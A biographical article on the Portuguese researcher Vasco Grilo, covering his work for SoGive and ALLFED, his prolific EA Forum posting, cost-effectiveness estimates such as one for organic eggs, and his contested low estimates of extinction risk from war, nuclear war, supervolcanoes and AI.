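# Vasco Grilo: career, Effective Altruism Forum writing and public views

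## Who is Vasco Grilo, and what work has he done?

Vasco Grilo is a Portuguese quantitative researcher who writes about cost-effectiveness, catastrophic risk and animal welfare, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum. He trained as an aerospace engineer in Lisbon, went into consulting, and then did research for several organisations, some of it as a volunteer. He describes himself on his Forum profile as "a generalist quantitative researcher" who is open to volunteering and paid work. Most of the public information about his career comes from Grilo himself. Other sources confirm his role at the charity analysts SoGive and his contribution to a set of papers about talent, but he is the only source for many of his smaller jobs.

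Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Its supporters spend much of their effort comparing options, such as what different charities would achieve with $1,000. The good a charity does per dollar is its cost-effectiveness. Supporters also compare very different causes, such as malaria, the caging of laying hens and the risk of an engineered pandemic, and they disagree about how to weigh them. Much of that debate takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where anyone can post and comment, and readers vote contributions up or down. Posts don't need an editor's approval or peer review, so a volunteer's spreadsheet can appear next to the work of a large foundation.

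### Education and consulting

Grilo studied aerospace engineering at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, from August 2015 to January 2021. He took the space track of an integrated master's, a single programme that combines a bachelor's and a master's. He spent the first year of the master's stage at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm on an Erasmus exchange. Grilo gives his overall grade as 18.26 out of 20.

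His thesis, *Preliminary Trajectory Design of a CubeSat Mission to a Near-Earth Object*, earned 19 out of 20. A CubeSat is a small satellite built from standard ten-centimetre cubes, and a near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's. CubeSats carry very little propellant, so designers use optimisation to find a route that reaches the target within the available fuel and time. Grilo did this kind of work in Matlab, and an abstract of the thesis went to the CubeSat Developers Workshop in March 2021.

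Grilo then moved from the space sector to consulting at Deloitte Portugal, where he helped draw up action plans for urban waste. He assisted with version 3.0 of the European Banking Authority's reporting framework, the standard templates banks use to report to their supervisors, and helped develop a tool for analysing risk indicators. He also supported the design of a business continuity management system, a set of plans for keeping an organisation running through a serious disruption.

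Grilo was already interested in effective altruism by then (he took an online Princeton University course on it in 2020), and he promoted it inside the firm. He suggested ways to apply the movement's principles to the PACT Fund, a Deloitte Portugal initiative that financed social projects run by non-profit organisations. He also promoted a guide to charitable giving among Deloitte's chief executives. The guide was from EACN, a network of consultants interested in effective altruism. It is unknown whether his efforts affected any funding or donations.

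Between March 2021 and March 2022 he also published articles in *Diferencial*, the student newspaper of his old university. The title of the first, *A vida que podemos salvar* ("The life we can save"), echoes *The Life You Can Save*, in which the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries should give far more to those in extreme poverty. In May 2021 he published the second part of an article on why people should eat fewer animal products, and in July a piece on Kelly Wanser and deliberate intervention in the climate. In the last article, in March 2022, he asked readers whether they could make a difference. He had therefore written about poverty, animals and large-scale risk before he wrote anything on the EA Forum. The earliest post on his own list of Forum writing dates from 29 March 2022, two days after the last *Diferencial* article.

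### SoGive

SoGive is a think tank, aligned with effective altruism (EA), that analyses charities for donors. Grilo's reviews for it date from November 2021 to October 2022. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities. Its June 2022 member profile, *Vasco Grilo*, describes him as a volunteer analyst at SoGive and a freelance EA analyst.

Much of Grilo's work at SoGive consisted of quick charity assessments, which its staff call shallow analyses. He wrote analyses of 12 of the 100 largest charities in the United Kingdom, and of Effektiv Spenden, a German group that directs donations to charities it considers effective. Few of the 12 British charities were obvious choices for an effective altruist donor. They included the Royal Opera House, the British Museum Trust, the Victoria and Albert Museum, the Oxford Diocesan Board of Finance, Jewish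 Care, Versus Arthritis and the National Deaf Children's Society. World Animal Protection was the only animal charity. Ranking such different charities requires a common measure of benefit, and Grilo has looked for such measures in nearly everything he has written since. He also proposed changes to SoGive's website and its method for shallow analyses.

SoGive ran a pilot grants programme in 2022 without committing to any one cause, so its team had to judge both how much a problem mattered and how good the proposed project was. Grilo lists six shallow and six in-depth grant analyses among his work. His in-depth study of the cost-effectiveness of tree planting appeared on the EA Forum in December 2022. He also reviewed other analysts' in-depth studies and strategy documents, and interviewed six potential volunteers.

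Early in his research career, Grilo also helped with a systematic review and meta-analysis, a study that gathers all the trials on a question and pools their results. It covered randomised trials of whether training in schools and universities can reduce people's biases in reasoning. Grilo screened 5,000 articles by title and abstract, read 260 in full, extracted the data from six, and commented on the results and discussion in the finished study.

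### ALLFED

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to keep people fed after a global catastrophe. Its researchers worry about events that could darken the sky and cool the planet, such as a nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and about several ordinary disasters striking at once, such as floods in one farming region and drought in another. ALLFED warns in *Resilient food solutions* that losing 5% or more of the world's calories, or of people's access to them, could lead to worldwide famine unless backup plans exist. The team does academic research and prepares response plans for governments.

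Grilo was working for ALLFED by May 2023, when he represented it at an international congress on risks at the University of Coimbra. His slides are a good introduction to ALLFED's work. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could greatly mitigate global famine* (Grilo, 2023) begins with the odds of three events that would put sunlight-blocking particles into the stratosphere: a 0.1% chance per century of a collision with an object at least a kilometre across, a one in six chance by 2100 of a volcanic eruption in one of the two highest classes, and a 13% chance by 2070 of a global nuclear war.

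He then presented results from ALLFED's linear optimisation model of the world food system. For each month after the catastrophe, the model calculates the fraction of humanity's calorie, protein and fat needs that the available food would meet. It searches for the plan that maximises the lowest of these fractions. A plan that fed everyone fully for eleven months but met only half of the need in the twelfth would therefore score one half. This is a sensible target for famine because people cannot survive a month without food, even if the average for the year is high.

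The test case was a severe nuclear winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Grilo took the adaptations in steps:

- With continued trade, and with crops for animal feed and biofuel going to people instead, major famine remained.
- Culling livestock and drawing on stored food helped, though not enough to eliminate famine.
- Resilient foods, on top of all this, could greatly reduce it.

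Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in a colder, darker world. ALLFED's list includes cold-tolerant crops, greenhouse crops, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from microbes that feed on methane. The favourable result depends heavily on assumptions that Grilo set out in the same talk: countries cooperate and keep trading, someone has already spent $30 million to $300 million on plans and development, and people can generally afford the food. Low-income countries would do worse than the global figures suggest. One open question he listed, on which the whole first step depends, was whether governments would trade or hoard in such a crisis.

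His own research for ALLFED covered several parts of this programme, including the cost of scaling up seaweed production, the rapid deployment of low-tech greenhouses, the integrated model, and the effects on biodiversity of reducing the impact of a food shock. He also studied electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can damage electronics over a wide area, and did outreach on making space infrastructure more resilient to them. His work on these pulses seems closer to his degree than any of his other later work.

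Grilo led the recruitment of PhD students for ALLFED. He structured the process, designed the questions and built the scoring system. He processed 57 applications and led 29 interviews, then supported the applications for PhD funding. Afterwards he estimated the cost-effectiveness of the recruitment. He also designed a questionnaire to assess who would fit ALLFED's Response Team.

Grilo (2024) opened *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* with a notice that he worked for ALLFED as a contractor and that the views were his own. He had reason to include the notice, since he argued in the post that people concerned with extinction should care much less about nuclear war.

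### Papers on talent and judgement

In January 2023 Grilo, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin posted three papers on PsyArXiv, a public archive of psychology papers, not all of them peer-reviewed. Atlas, a fellowship for ambitious young people, had commissioned the papers to learn how to find extremely gifted people, what measures other than IQ might work, and what elite firms and talent programmes do in practice. Leech estimates that he spent about 80 hours on all three, so they were fairly quick reviews of other people's research.

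The paper on judgement, *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics* (Leech, Yagudin and Grilo, 2023), is the most relevant to Grilo's later work, which consists largely of estimates under uncertainty. It starts from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's complaint that intelligence tests miss rational thinking. An IQ test measures what people can do when told to try their hardest, but much everyday reasoning is automatic, and clever people do foolish things.

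They looked first at the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Scores on the test correlate with IQ at between 0.31 and 0.61. But in one experiment, they explained a further 11.2% of the variation in performance on reasoning problems after the researchers had allowed for IQ and thinking style. Because the test is so well known, about half of new participants have already seen the questions. Leech and colleagues therefore sketched a harder version for exceptionally talented people, with the counterintuitive problems hidden among mundane ones.

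They were less enthusiastic about Stanovich's Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a longer test with roughly twenty parts. Its scores correlate at 0.695 with a composite measure of cognitive ability, which means that measured intelligence accounts for almost half of the variation (0.48) in a test designed to measure something else. The three authors searched the papers citing the test and found no further work on its measurement properties. They concluded that its practical interest was limited because nobody had shown that it predicts important outcomes better than IQ does.

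Both tests define good thinking as the absence of errors. The positive definition is based instead on superforecasters, the top 2% or so of the thousands of people who took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their accuracy rose with practice, whereas luck alone would have pulled it back towards the average. A prediction market made up of top forecasters also beat one made up of US intelligence staff by 10% on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes.

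Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, but a year-long tournament is a slow way to find good forecasters. Suggested quicker signals, which are weaker, include calibration games, in which players state how sure they are of each answer, and how finely someone grades their probabilities. On one task that tests whether people look for the right evidence, 41% of superforecasters chose correctly, compared with 36% of ordinary forecasters and 32% of undergraduates. The difference between the groups is real, but it is of little use for picking out one gifted applicant.

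Grilo also worked on related subjects, including the record of the forecasting platform Metaculus and whether the number of founders affects an organisation's success. In April 2023, he published a Forum post assessing the impact of Giving What We Can.

### Short research and review jobs

His other work consists of small projects on a wide range of topics. He did quantitative research to inform which Nigerian states and Pakistani regions would be targeted by a programme of kangaroo care, in which a parent holds a premature or underweight newborn skin to skin against their chest. He examined how well prizes encourage innovation and analysed the costs and benefits of the XPRIZE, a series of large awards for technical feats. He also looked into whether respirators could become cheaper, ranked ideas for raising incomes, and researched engineered pandemics and early warning signs of unemployment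 from advanced AI.

One group of tasks concerned formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that software meets its specification. Grilo searched for the main publications, research groups and companies using large language models for it. He also red-teamed a proposal for a new research organisation in the field, looking for ways the plan could fail.

Many of the remaining jobs concerned animals. He estimated how many eggs and how much poultry meat companies use, which helps campaigners judge how many birds a company's promise would affect. He investigated whether it would be worth founding a group to promote egg replacements, or one to run Veganuary campaigns, which ask people to eat vegan food for a month. He reviewed an analysis by Nuño Sempere and Saulius Šimčikas of the animal charity Anima International's work in Poland, and assessed effects on soil animals. He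 also looked for flaws in the estimates behind suffering-adjusted days. Ambitious Impact, which helps people found charities, developed this unit to compare pain of different intensities across species.

Grilo has sometimes advised both sides of a dispute. Vince Mak of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, asked him one January about the methods in its cost-effectiveness analyses. A main difficulty was estimating how many years sooner a reform happens because of a campaign, which analysts mostly have to guess. Grilo replied within four days. In May 2025, Adam Hebert of Vetted Causes, a critic of the evaluator's work, asked him to look at its analysis of how much the advocacy group Sinergia Animal had helped pigs in 2023.

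Hebert objected that Sinergia should get no credit for piglets covered by the pork producer Alibem's commitments. Those piglets made up 54.4% of the programme's estimated impact. Grilo (2025), in *Should Sinergia Animal be credited for helping Alibem’s piglets?*, basically agreed. He added that the pig work took only a small part of Sinergia's spending, so the objection had little direct bearing on the recommendation of the charity as a whole, but he thought such analyses deserved more scrutiny in general.

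Grilo has also given feedback on strategy, taken part in board meetings and advised people on their careers. In March 2025 he attended Animal Advocacy Careers' course on policy careers, which centred on a week in Brussels. By May he had put "I am open to work" at the top of his Forum profile. In the current version, he says he is also open to volunteering and invites readers to suggest topics for his posts.

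## How did he come to write so much on the EA Forum, and how does he work?

The first post on Grilo's list of Forum writing estimates the cost-effectiveness of sending personal messages. In April 2022 he added short pieces on donating a kidney, on the climate donations that would offset a lifetime of emissions, and on how few seabirds die from plastic compared with the fish that people catch. He also shared notes on his reading, including notes on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, about why people cannot take expected value estimates literally. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Readers later raised much the same concern about Grilo's own figures.

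### From reading notes to a post every five days

Many of his later contributions are linkposts, which link to work published elsewhere, often with a summary or excerpts. The table counts them together with crossposts, which reproduce another author's text. The figures up to June 2024 come from his own list, and those for 2026 come from his Forum page.

| Period | All posts | Linkposts and crossposts | Other posts |
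|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March to December 2022 | 44 | 1 | 43 |
| 2023 | 37 | 13 | 24 |
| January to June 2024 | 36 | 17 | 19 |
| 20 June to 23 September 2026 | 20 | 17 | 3 |

His 43 other posts from 2022 include eight summaries or sets of reading notes and several questions to readers, so his own analyses have not become much more frequent since he started. They were rare in the summer of 2026. Linkposts account for most of the growth in his number of posts.

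They also help him keep to a schedule. In 2023 he posted on nine Saturdays in a row, from late May to late July. From January 2024 he posted about every five days, and the posts in the 2026 list are all exactly five days apart, a rate of 73 a year. His subjects vary widely. The EA Forum (2025) archive has his break-even analysis of zinc supplements for colds, posted on 6 October 2025, and in November he linked to an essay on when to suppress speech. His 2026 linkposts are mostly about consciousness, decision theory and the economics of advanced AI.

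By late September 2026 Grilo had 11,983 karma, the Forum's running score of votes on a user's posts and comments. *ea forum cards*, a 2026 project that used a language model to score posts by the 30 users with the most karma, included him. His 20 latest posts had earned only about 17 points each on average, so his total seems to come more from how much he posts than from a few very popular posts.

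Comments are a large part of that volume. Matt Brooks counted 1,134 by Grilo in his analysis of Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Brooks also ranked authors with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, by treating each comment as a link from the commenter to the post's author. Grilo's score was 8.9 times that of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which ranked 37th. The ranking measures attention, not agreement, and someone who posts every five days gives people many chances to comment.

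### Why he writes

In a job notice on the Forum in early 2024, Grilo offered to volunteer part-time or take paid work. He said he typically asked for $20 an hour, roughly twice the world's average output per person. He would only take work he thought was more cost-effective than writing EA Forum posts, which was how he guessed he was spending his spare hours.

His posts also served as his portfolio. Under "skills and background" he listed the topics he had written about, including transparency and scepticism about AI risk. He asked readers whether his posts had any value, what he should write next, and which jobs he might be underrating. Seth Ariel Green, who writes about randomised trials, later told him that it was reasonable to use the Forum as an extended job interview and that he was doing it well. But Green doubted that writing so often about soil animals was good for Grilo's career.

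### How he builds an estimate

Grilo starts from "expectational total hedonistic utilitarianism", which he wrote that he strongly endorses in the comments on *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, an October 2025 post. On this view, the best action is the one with the highest expected total of happiness minus suffering, summed over every being that can feel. Averting an hour of suffering counts as much as creating an hour of equally intense happiness. This lets him compare hens, people and shrimp on one scale. Someone who thinks that animals have rights, or that extreme pain matters out of proportion to its intensity, could accept all his data and still reject his conclusions.

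He then breaks the question into factors, takes each from a published source where he can, and multiplies them. He usually shows the arithmetic in brackets beside each result and links to a spreadsheet, so readers can replace any number they disagree with. He often uses the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell as a benchmark. When one factor dominates the answer, he may try a range of values for it. In the October 2025 post (Grilo, 2025), he assumed that an animal's capacity for welfare scales with some power of its number of neurons, and repeated the calculation for powers from 0 to 2.

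He also asks for corrections, and opened *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (Grilo, 2025) by inviting feedback about anything, anonymous or not. He has backed some of his views with public bets.

### An example: organic eggs

In June 2024 Grilo estimated how much good a shopper in the European Union does by buying organic eggs instead of barn eggs, which come from hens kept indoors without cages. He used a Fermi estimate, which multiplies a few approximate factors. A comment by Johannes Ackva had made him wonder how the best ways of helping animals compare with a basic one, just as people compare the best health charities with giving people cash.

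Moving one hen from barn to organic conditions for a year costs $37.80. At the start of April, organic eggs cost €4.1 per kilogram and barn eggs €2.3, a difference of €1.8, or $1.93. The EU produces 6.26 million tonnes of eggs a year, or 96 billion eggs, so an egg weighs about 65 grams and an organic one costs 12.6 cents more. A hen lays around 300 eggs a year, which brings the total to $37.80.

To estimate the benefit, Grilo needed to know how bad a barn hen's life is. The Welfare Footprint Project estimates how long hens spend in four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Grilo counted hurtful pain as 10 times as bad as annoying pain, disabling pain as 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. This makes excruciating pain a million times as bad as annoying pain. The weights are his own judgement. He has since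 explained that he feels roughly indifferent between 0.864 seconds of excruciating pain and ten days of annoying pain, which gives the same ratio.

He treated sleep as neutral and assumed that the good experiences in a hen's waking life are as intense as hurtful pain. For a chicken's welfare range, the gap between the best and worst welfare it can have per unit of time, he used 0.332 of the human range, the median estimate of the research group Rethink Priorities. He calculated a barn hen's welfare as −0.580, where 1 is the welfare of an average person over the same period.

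He had no similar data for organic hens. He speculated that an organic hen is as well off within her own welfare range as an average person is within theirs, which makes her welfare +0.332. The improvement is then 0.912 human-years per hen per year, or 0.0241 human-years per dollar. People spend about 87% of their lives in good health, so he multiplied by 0.870 to get 0.0210 DALYs averted per dollar. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost, so this is about $48 per healthy year.

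He estimated the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities at 0.00994 DALYs per dollar, or about $101 per healthy year. He estimated that organic eggs were 2.11 times as cost-effective as those charities. Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare, which press companies to buy cage-free eggs or meat from better-kept chickens, were 714 times as cost-effective as the eggs, according to the estimate he used at the time.

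Grilo compared that ratio with one for people. The average EU income was 140 times what recipients of the cash charity GiveDirectly lived on, and GiveWell looked for charities ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. If a dollar is worth 140 times as much to someone 140 times poorer, such charities do 1,400 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to an average European. The gap between good and ordinary options might therefore be similar for animals and people, though he warned that this was only one comparison.

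A reader, Blake Hannagan, questioned Grilo's value for organic hens. These hens still break their keel bones, which causes much of the suffering of laying hens. Hannagan calculated that if organic hens suffered half as much as barn hens, the campaigns would be 2,247 times as cost-effective as organic eggs. Under the same assumption, the eggs would be only about two-thirds as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, reversing Grilo's other result.

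Grilo thanked Hannagan and calculated that his guess implied that moving a hen from a barn to an organic farm would help her 81.6% as much as moving her from a cage to a barn. He found this reasonable but hard to judge, and said he would like data from the Welfare Footprint Project. He also corrected a sentence in his reply that referred to an earlier draft of the estimate. Because Grilo had published every step, Hannagan could find the weakest one and test it within a few lines. Even the first digit of 2.11 depends on a guess, so the third means little.

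Grilo has also withdrawn larger claims. In April 2023 he argued that more global warming might be good because it would lessen the food shocks caused by a darkened sky. By early 2024 he no longer endorsed the argument's premises.

### Reviews of EA institutions

Grilo has applied the same approach to the organisations that effective altruists rely on. In July 2022 he asked why GiveWell did not publish lower and upper estimates for its top charities, and in January 2023 he wrote about finding bugs in its analyses. He published an assessment of Giving What We Can that April, and in July he published a post on the evidence and transparency of several groups that promote effective giving.

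In December 2023 he asked whether 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, should be more open about how it ranks problems and careers. Three months later he estimated the cost-effectiveness of its one-on-one advice.

He pressed Open Philanthropy on similar points. In March 2024 he asked whether the main text of its write-ups for large grants should be longer than one paragraph, and in April whether it should build detailed quantitative models of global catastrophic risk. He also asked Lewis Bollard, who leads its farm animal work, the question about write-ups. Bollard had said in an interview that his team checks each step by which a project is supposed to succeed and tries to put numbers on it. Grilo asked him to share those analyses.

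He also examines smaller claims. When the organisers of a plant-based diet programme reported that over 80% of participants planned to continue, Grilo asked how many of the 7 million people reached had answered the survey. He distrusted a similar result from Veganuary because only about one person had responded for every 4,200 reported participants. Such a small group may consist largely of the most committed people.

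### Drafting with AI

In August 2026 Grilo published a linkpost on a book chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden about the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk. He stated at the top that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had written the summary and two objections "after some iteration". The ideas behind the objections were his, and he had read the chapter and thought the summary accurate. Alexandrie said it looked correct after a very quick skim, and pushed him to shorten it. The final version was still a third as long as the chapter's main text.

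Grilo did not have to disclose any of this. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) introduced a disclosure rule in May, but the revised version of 3 July replaced it with automatic labels based on an AI-text detector. Grilo would drop the labels, arguing that they encourage readers to judge a post by who or what wrote it, when they should judge it by its content. He also told the Forum's staff that the site had labelled one of his posts as more than 90% human-written, when he had written only the first sentence.

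Grilo has used AI for inputs to his analyses as well as for prose. In the October 2025 post on animal farming, he relied on guesses from Google's Gemini 2.5 about which habitats new farmland would replace. He argued that other plausible answers would not change his conclusion, because cropland and pasture have fewer soil animals of most kinds than nearly any habitat they might replace.

### What readers make of it

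Readers have praised both his linkposts and his original work. Replying to the 2024 job notice, a reader named Toby wrote that people underuse linkposts and that Grilo's were a really great example. Grilo encourages others to linkpost their work too, and has suggested that people who write short pieces post the full text on the Forum.

The main complaint is that Grilo bases firm advice on very uncertain inputs, and it came up repeatedly in the comments on *More animal farming increases animal welfare*. Guillaume, a newcomer, thought a 55% probability that soil animals have bad lives was too close to even odds to support any advice about food. Nick called Grilo "a mathematical utilitarian in a pretty pure form" who makes strong recommendations on little evidence and changes them after further calculations. He did not see how a community could act on advice that might be reversed.

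Grilo replied that he recommends one option over another if he thinks it does more good per dollar in expectation, but that his numbers don't include everything he knows, so other considerations can decide between options with close estimates. He agreed that constant switching is wasteful. For instance, someone who spent a year moving into a career with 0.1% more impact would need 1,000 years to make up for the lost year. When he can't tell whether an action helps or harms, he often prefers to fund research that would settle the question, but he would rather share an uncertain view than stay agnostic. His reply answers Nick's point about switching better than it answers Guillaume's, because in the same post he recommended both the research and a change in diet that the research might show to be harmful.

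Green considered the work a healthy contribution to effective altruism, but found it hard to engage with because he had no idea how to check its main assumptions, even in theory. He suggested that Grilo write a primer explaining why he reasons this way. Another reader, Mo, had GPT-5 draft one, and Grilo called it "a pretty good sketch", though partly out of date.

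## Why did he stop giving priority to catastrophic risk?

For years, most of Grilo's donations went to reducing catastrophic risk. In June 2024 he reported that 78% of his donations to date had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on AI safety. In early 2023 he had written about the long-term benefits of preventing famine after a nuclear war, the problem ALLFED works on. But in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* he wrote that he had become "increasingly sceptical about the value of existential risk mitigation". He now thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare.

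Extinction risk is the probability that humans die out over a given period. Existential risk is the broader probability of losing most of the future's potential value, through extinction or otherwise, such as through a permanent global dictatorship. Many effective altruists prioritize reducing these risks because the future could contain a vast number of people, so even a small reduction seems very valuable. Grilo came to think that others had overestimated both the risks and the value of reducing them.

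He credits part of the change to the philosopher David Thorstad, who has written a series of posts on exaggerated risks. Grilo found no decisive argument against existential risk work in them, but they made him less willing to defer to the movement's leading thinkers before he had examined their arguments. He first examined the arguments about nuclear war. The Forum's topic page *Nuclear risk skepticism* lists his posts on nuclear winter (13 August 2023), famine deaths (14 October 2023) and the risk of extinction (25 February 2024). Over the same period he studied terrorism, conventional war and supervolcanoes.

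### Extrapolating from past wars

Stephen Clare, who has written about the risk of great power conflict, had estimated a chance of about 1% that a war would cause human extinction this century. Grilo thought this was far too high. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post from the winter of 2023–24, he made his own estimate from a dataset of the combatants who died in wars each year from 1816 to 2014:

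1. He divided each year's deaths by the world's population, and assumed that wars killed as many civilians as combatants.
2. He kept the deadliest 10% of years, because the pattern among the worst years may differ from the pattern among ordinary ones.
3. He fitted 111 types of probability distribution to those years. Each is a curve that gives the probability of a death toll of any size.
4. He extended the curves to the death of everyone on Earth, and took the median result from the 100 that fitted best.

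The result was an annual risk of extinction from war of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion. This estimate extrapolates the curves far beyond the data. On Grilo's assumption, war killed about 0.3% of the world's population even in the worst year, so extinction would need a death toll more than 300 times as high.

Most of the curves fit the known years almost equally well, but extending them beyond those years gives an annual risk of anywhere from 0 to 2.95%. A power law, the type of curve Clare relied on, gave 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's figure. Under a power law, a war that kills 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion as a war that kills 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. Since there aren't 80 billion people, Grilo argued that the true curve must fall faster at some point. A related distribution that allows for an upper limit gave a risk of exactly zero.

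The mean of the same 100 results is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that someone with ten models and little evidence about which is right should use something close to their mean. Grilo replied that a mean effectively ignores the very low estimates, and that medians had performed better than means on questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. He then asked the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who saw the appeal of the median but also preferred the mean.

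Greenblatt and Sevilla have the better argument. Someone who gives the power law even a 1% chance of being right should put the annual risk at no less than about 1 in 800,000, whatever the other curves imply. Reaching Grilo's figure would require giving the power law a chance of less than 1 in 1.9 billion. But Grilo did find a good reason to doubt the high estimates. For the risk to be as high as Clare estimated, a war that killed 10% of humanity in a year would need at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this framing compelling and suggested his estimate might be about ten times too high.

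Clare still thought Grilo had overcorrected. He argued that globalisation and new weapons had changed how large a war could be, so the wars of the 19th century were a poor guide. He also found it hard to believe in one extinction every 15 trillion years, given today's nuclear arsenals and conflicts. Grilo answered that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since 1962. He added that weapons had improved for six centuries without a clear trend in the share of people who die in conflicts. That is useful evidence about most wars, but no war in those centuries involved both sides using nuclear weapons.

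Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepted that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but hoped they would show how much room there was to disagree with high estimates.

In mid-2024 he estimated the risk again in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using data from 1400 to 2000 that included civilian deaths. The early records are very incomplete. Peter Brecke, who collected the data, guessed that they captured only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400, so Grilo scaled up the figures accordingly. This time he relied mainly on power laws and fitted them to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. His estimate of the annual extinction risk was about 0.001% when he included every year in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of the population. When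 he included only the 32 worst years, it fell to 8.98 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 110 billion.

Grilo put more weight on the lower figure because the worst years are the closest to extinction, and he thought 32 years were a large enough sample. But the very worst years in his adjusted data fall around the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 may come from the same conflict. They are much weaker evidence than 32 separate wars would be.

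### Nuclear war

Past wars can't show what a large nuclear war would do to food supplies, so Grilo combined his war figure with a direct estimate. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* he multiplied three probabilities for a random year between 2025 and 2050:

- **A nuclear weapon explodes in war: 1.31%.** This comes from a Metaculus forecast in January 2024, which gave a 29% chance of it happening before 2050.
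- **The world then produces too little food: 4.22%.** Grilo ran a simulation with a million random draws for the number of explosions, the share aimed at civilian targets and the soot they would send into the stratosphere. He based the soot on two published estimates that differ by a factor of 68.
- **The shortage leads to extinction: one in a million.** A typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

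The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. He then took the geometric mean of this and the war figure, which means multiplying the two and taking the square root:

√(6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

This is about 1 in 170 billion a year. A geometric mean gives a low estimate much more influence than an ordinary average does. Here, the ordinary average would be 47 times as high.

The third probability is the weakest. A reader named Michael commented that a million years is how long a mammal species typically lasts, whereas Grilo needed the chance of extinction after a collapse in food production. If the chance is one in a million with or without a nuclear war, the same reasoning implies that nuclear war adds no risk. Grilo replied that modern humans produce far more food than they need, so they would be in the position of an ordinary mammal only after such a collapse. This analogy can't establish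 the chance to within a factor of ten or even a thousand. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, had guessed 0.001% to 0.01% for a more severe case, which is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure.

Another commenter asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions this confidently and expect to be wrong only once. The commenter argued that if there's a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the best estimate must be at least 0.0001%, even if the risk is probably close to zero. Grilo agreed with the principle, but still expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. Superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk had given a median annual risk 602,000 times his, and for them to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. Grilo thought that would be very surprising, but the commenter disagreed, because when a model gives an extremely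 low risk, nearly all the real risk can come from the chance that the model is wrong. Banks' models of mortgage securities had failed in this way before the financial crisis.

The commenter is right about this, so Grilo's exact figure isn't very reliable. His broader point is stronger, since another critic, who thought he had neglected the indirect effects of nuclear war, agreed that nuclear war shouldn't be a priority as a direct cause of extinction. This critic worried more that a war could wreck the democracies, release stocks of biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI. Grilo considered these effects important but poorly understood, and thought donors who cared about them should work on them directly.

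### Supervolcanoes and AI

Grilo used a similar method for a supervolcanic eruption. He took the annual chance of an eruption that cools the planet by at least 5 °C to be 1 in 30 million, and multiplied it by the same one in a million chance of extinction. Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, agreed that an eruption alone was extremely unlikely to end humanity. But he objected that Grilo had relied on one new climate paper, and that eruptions could make people more vulnerable to wars and other disasters.

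The table compares Grilo's estimates with those the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated existential risk, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

| Cause | Grilo's annual extinction risk | Date of his estimate | Ord's annual existential risk, 2021–2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 100,000 | February 2024 | about 1 in 950 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 170 billion | February 2024 | 1 in 100,000 |
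| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 30 trillion | first half of 2024 | 1 in 1 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 45 trillion | February 2024 | 1 in 100 million |
| All causes, over the next ten years | 1 in 10 million | June 2024 | – |

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes the uncertainty about extinction as deep because all of these events would be very rare or have no precedent. That uncertainty counts against Ord's guesses as well as Grilo's calculations.

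Grilo still took AI fairly seriously in February 2024. He thought the best comparison was with species that die out when they meet a new competitor. He therefore started from a typical mammal species' annual extinction risk, one in a million, and raised it tenfold on his own judgement. By this estimate, AI was 1.69 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, and he advised donors who wanted to prevent extinction to focus on AI.

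Yet by June his guess for the risk from all causes together was 100 times lower than the figure he had published for AI alone in February. That figure covers 2025 to 2050 and the June guess covers only the next ten years, so he may have expected most of the danger to come later. He gave no calculation for the June guess.

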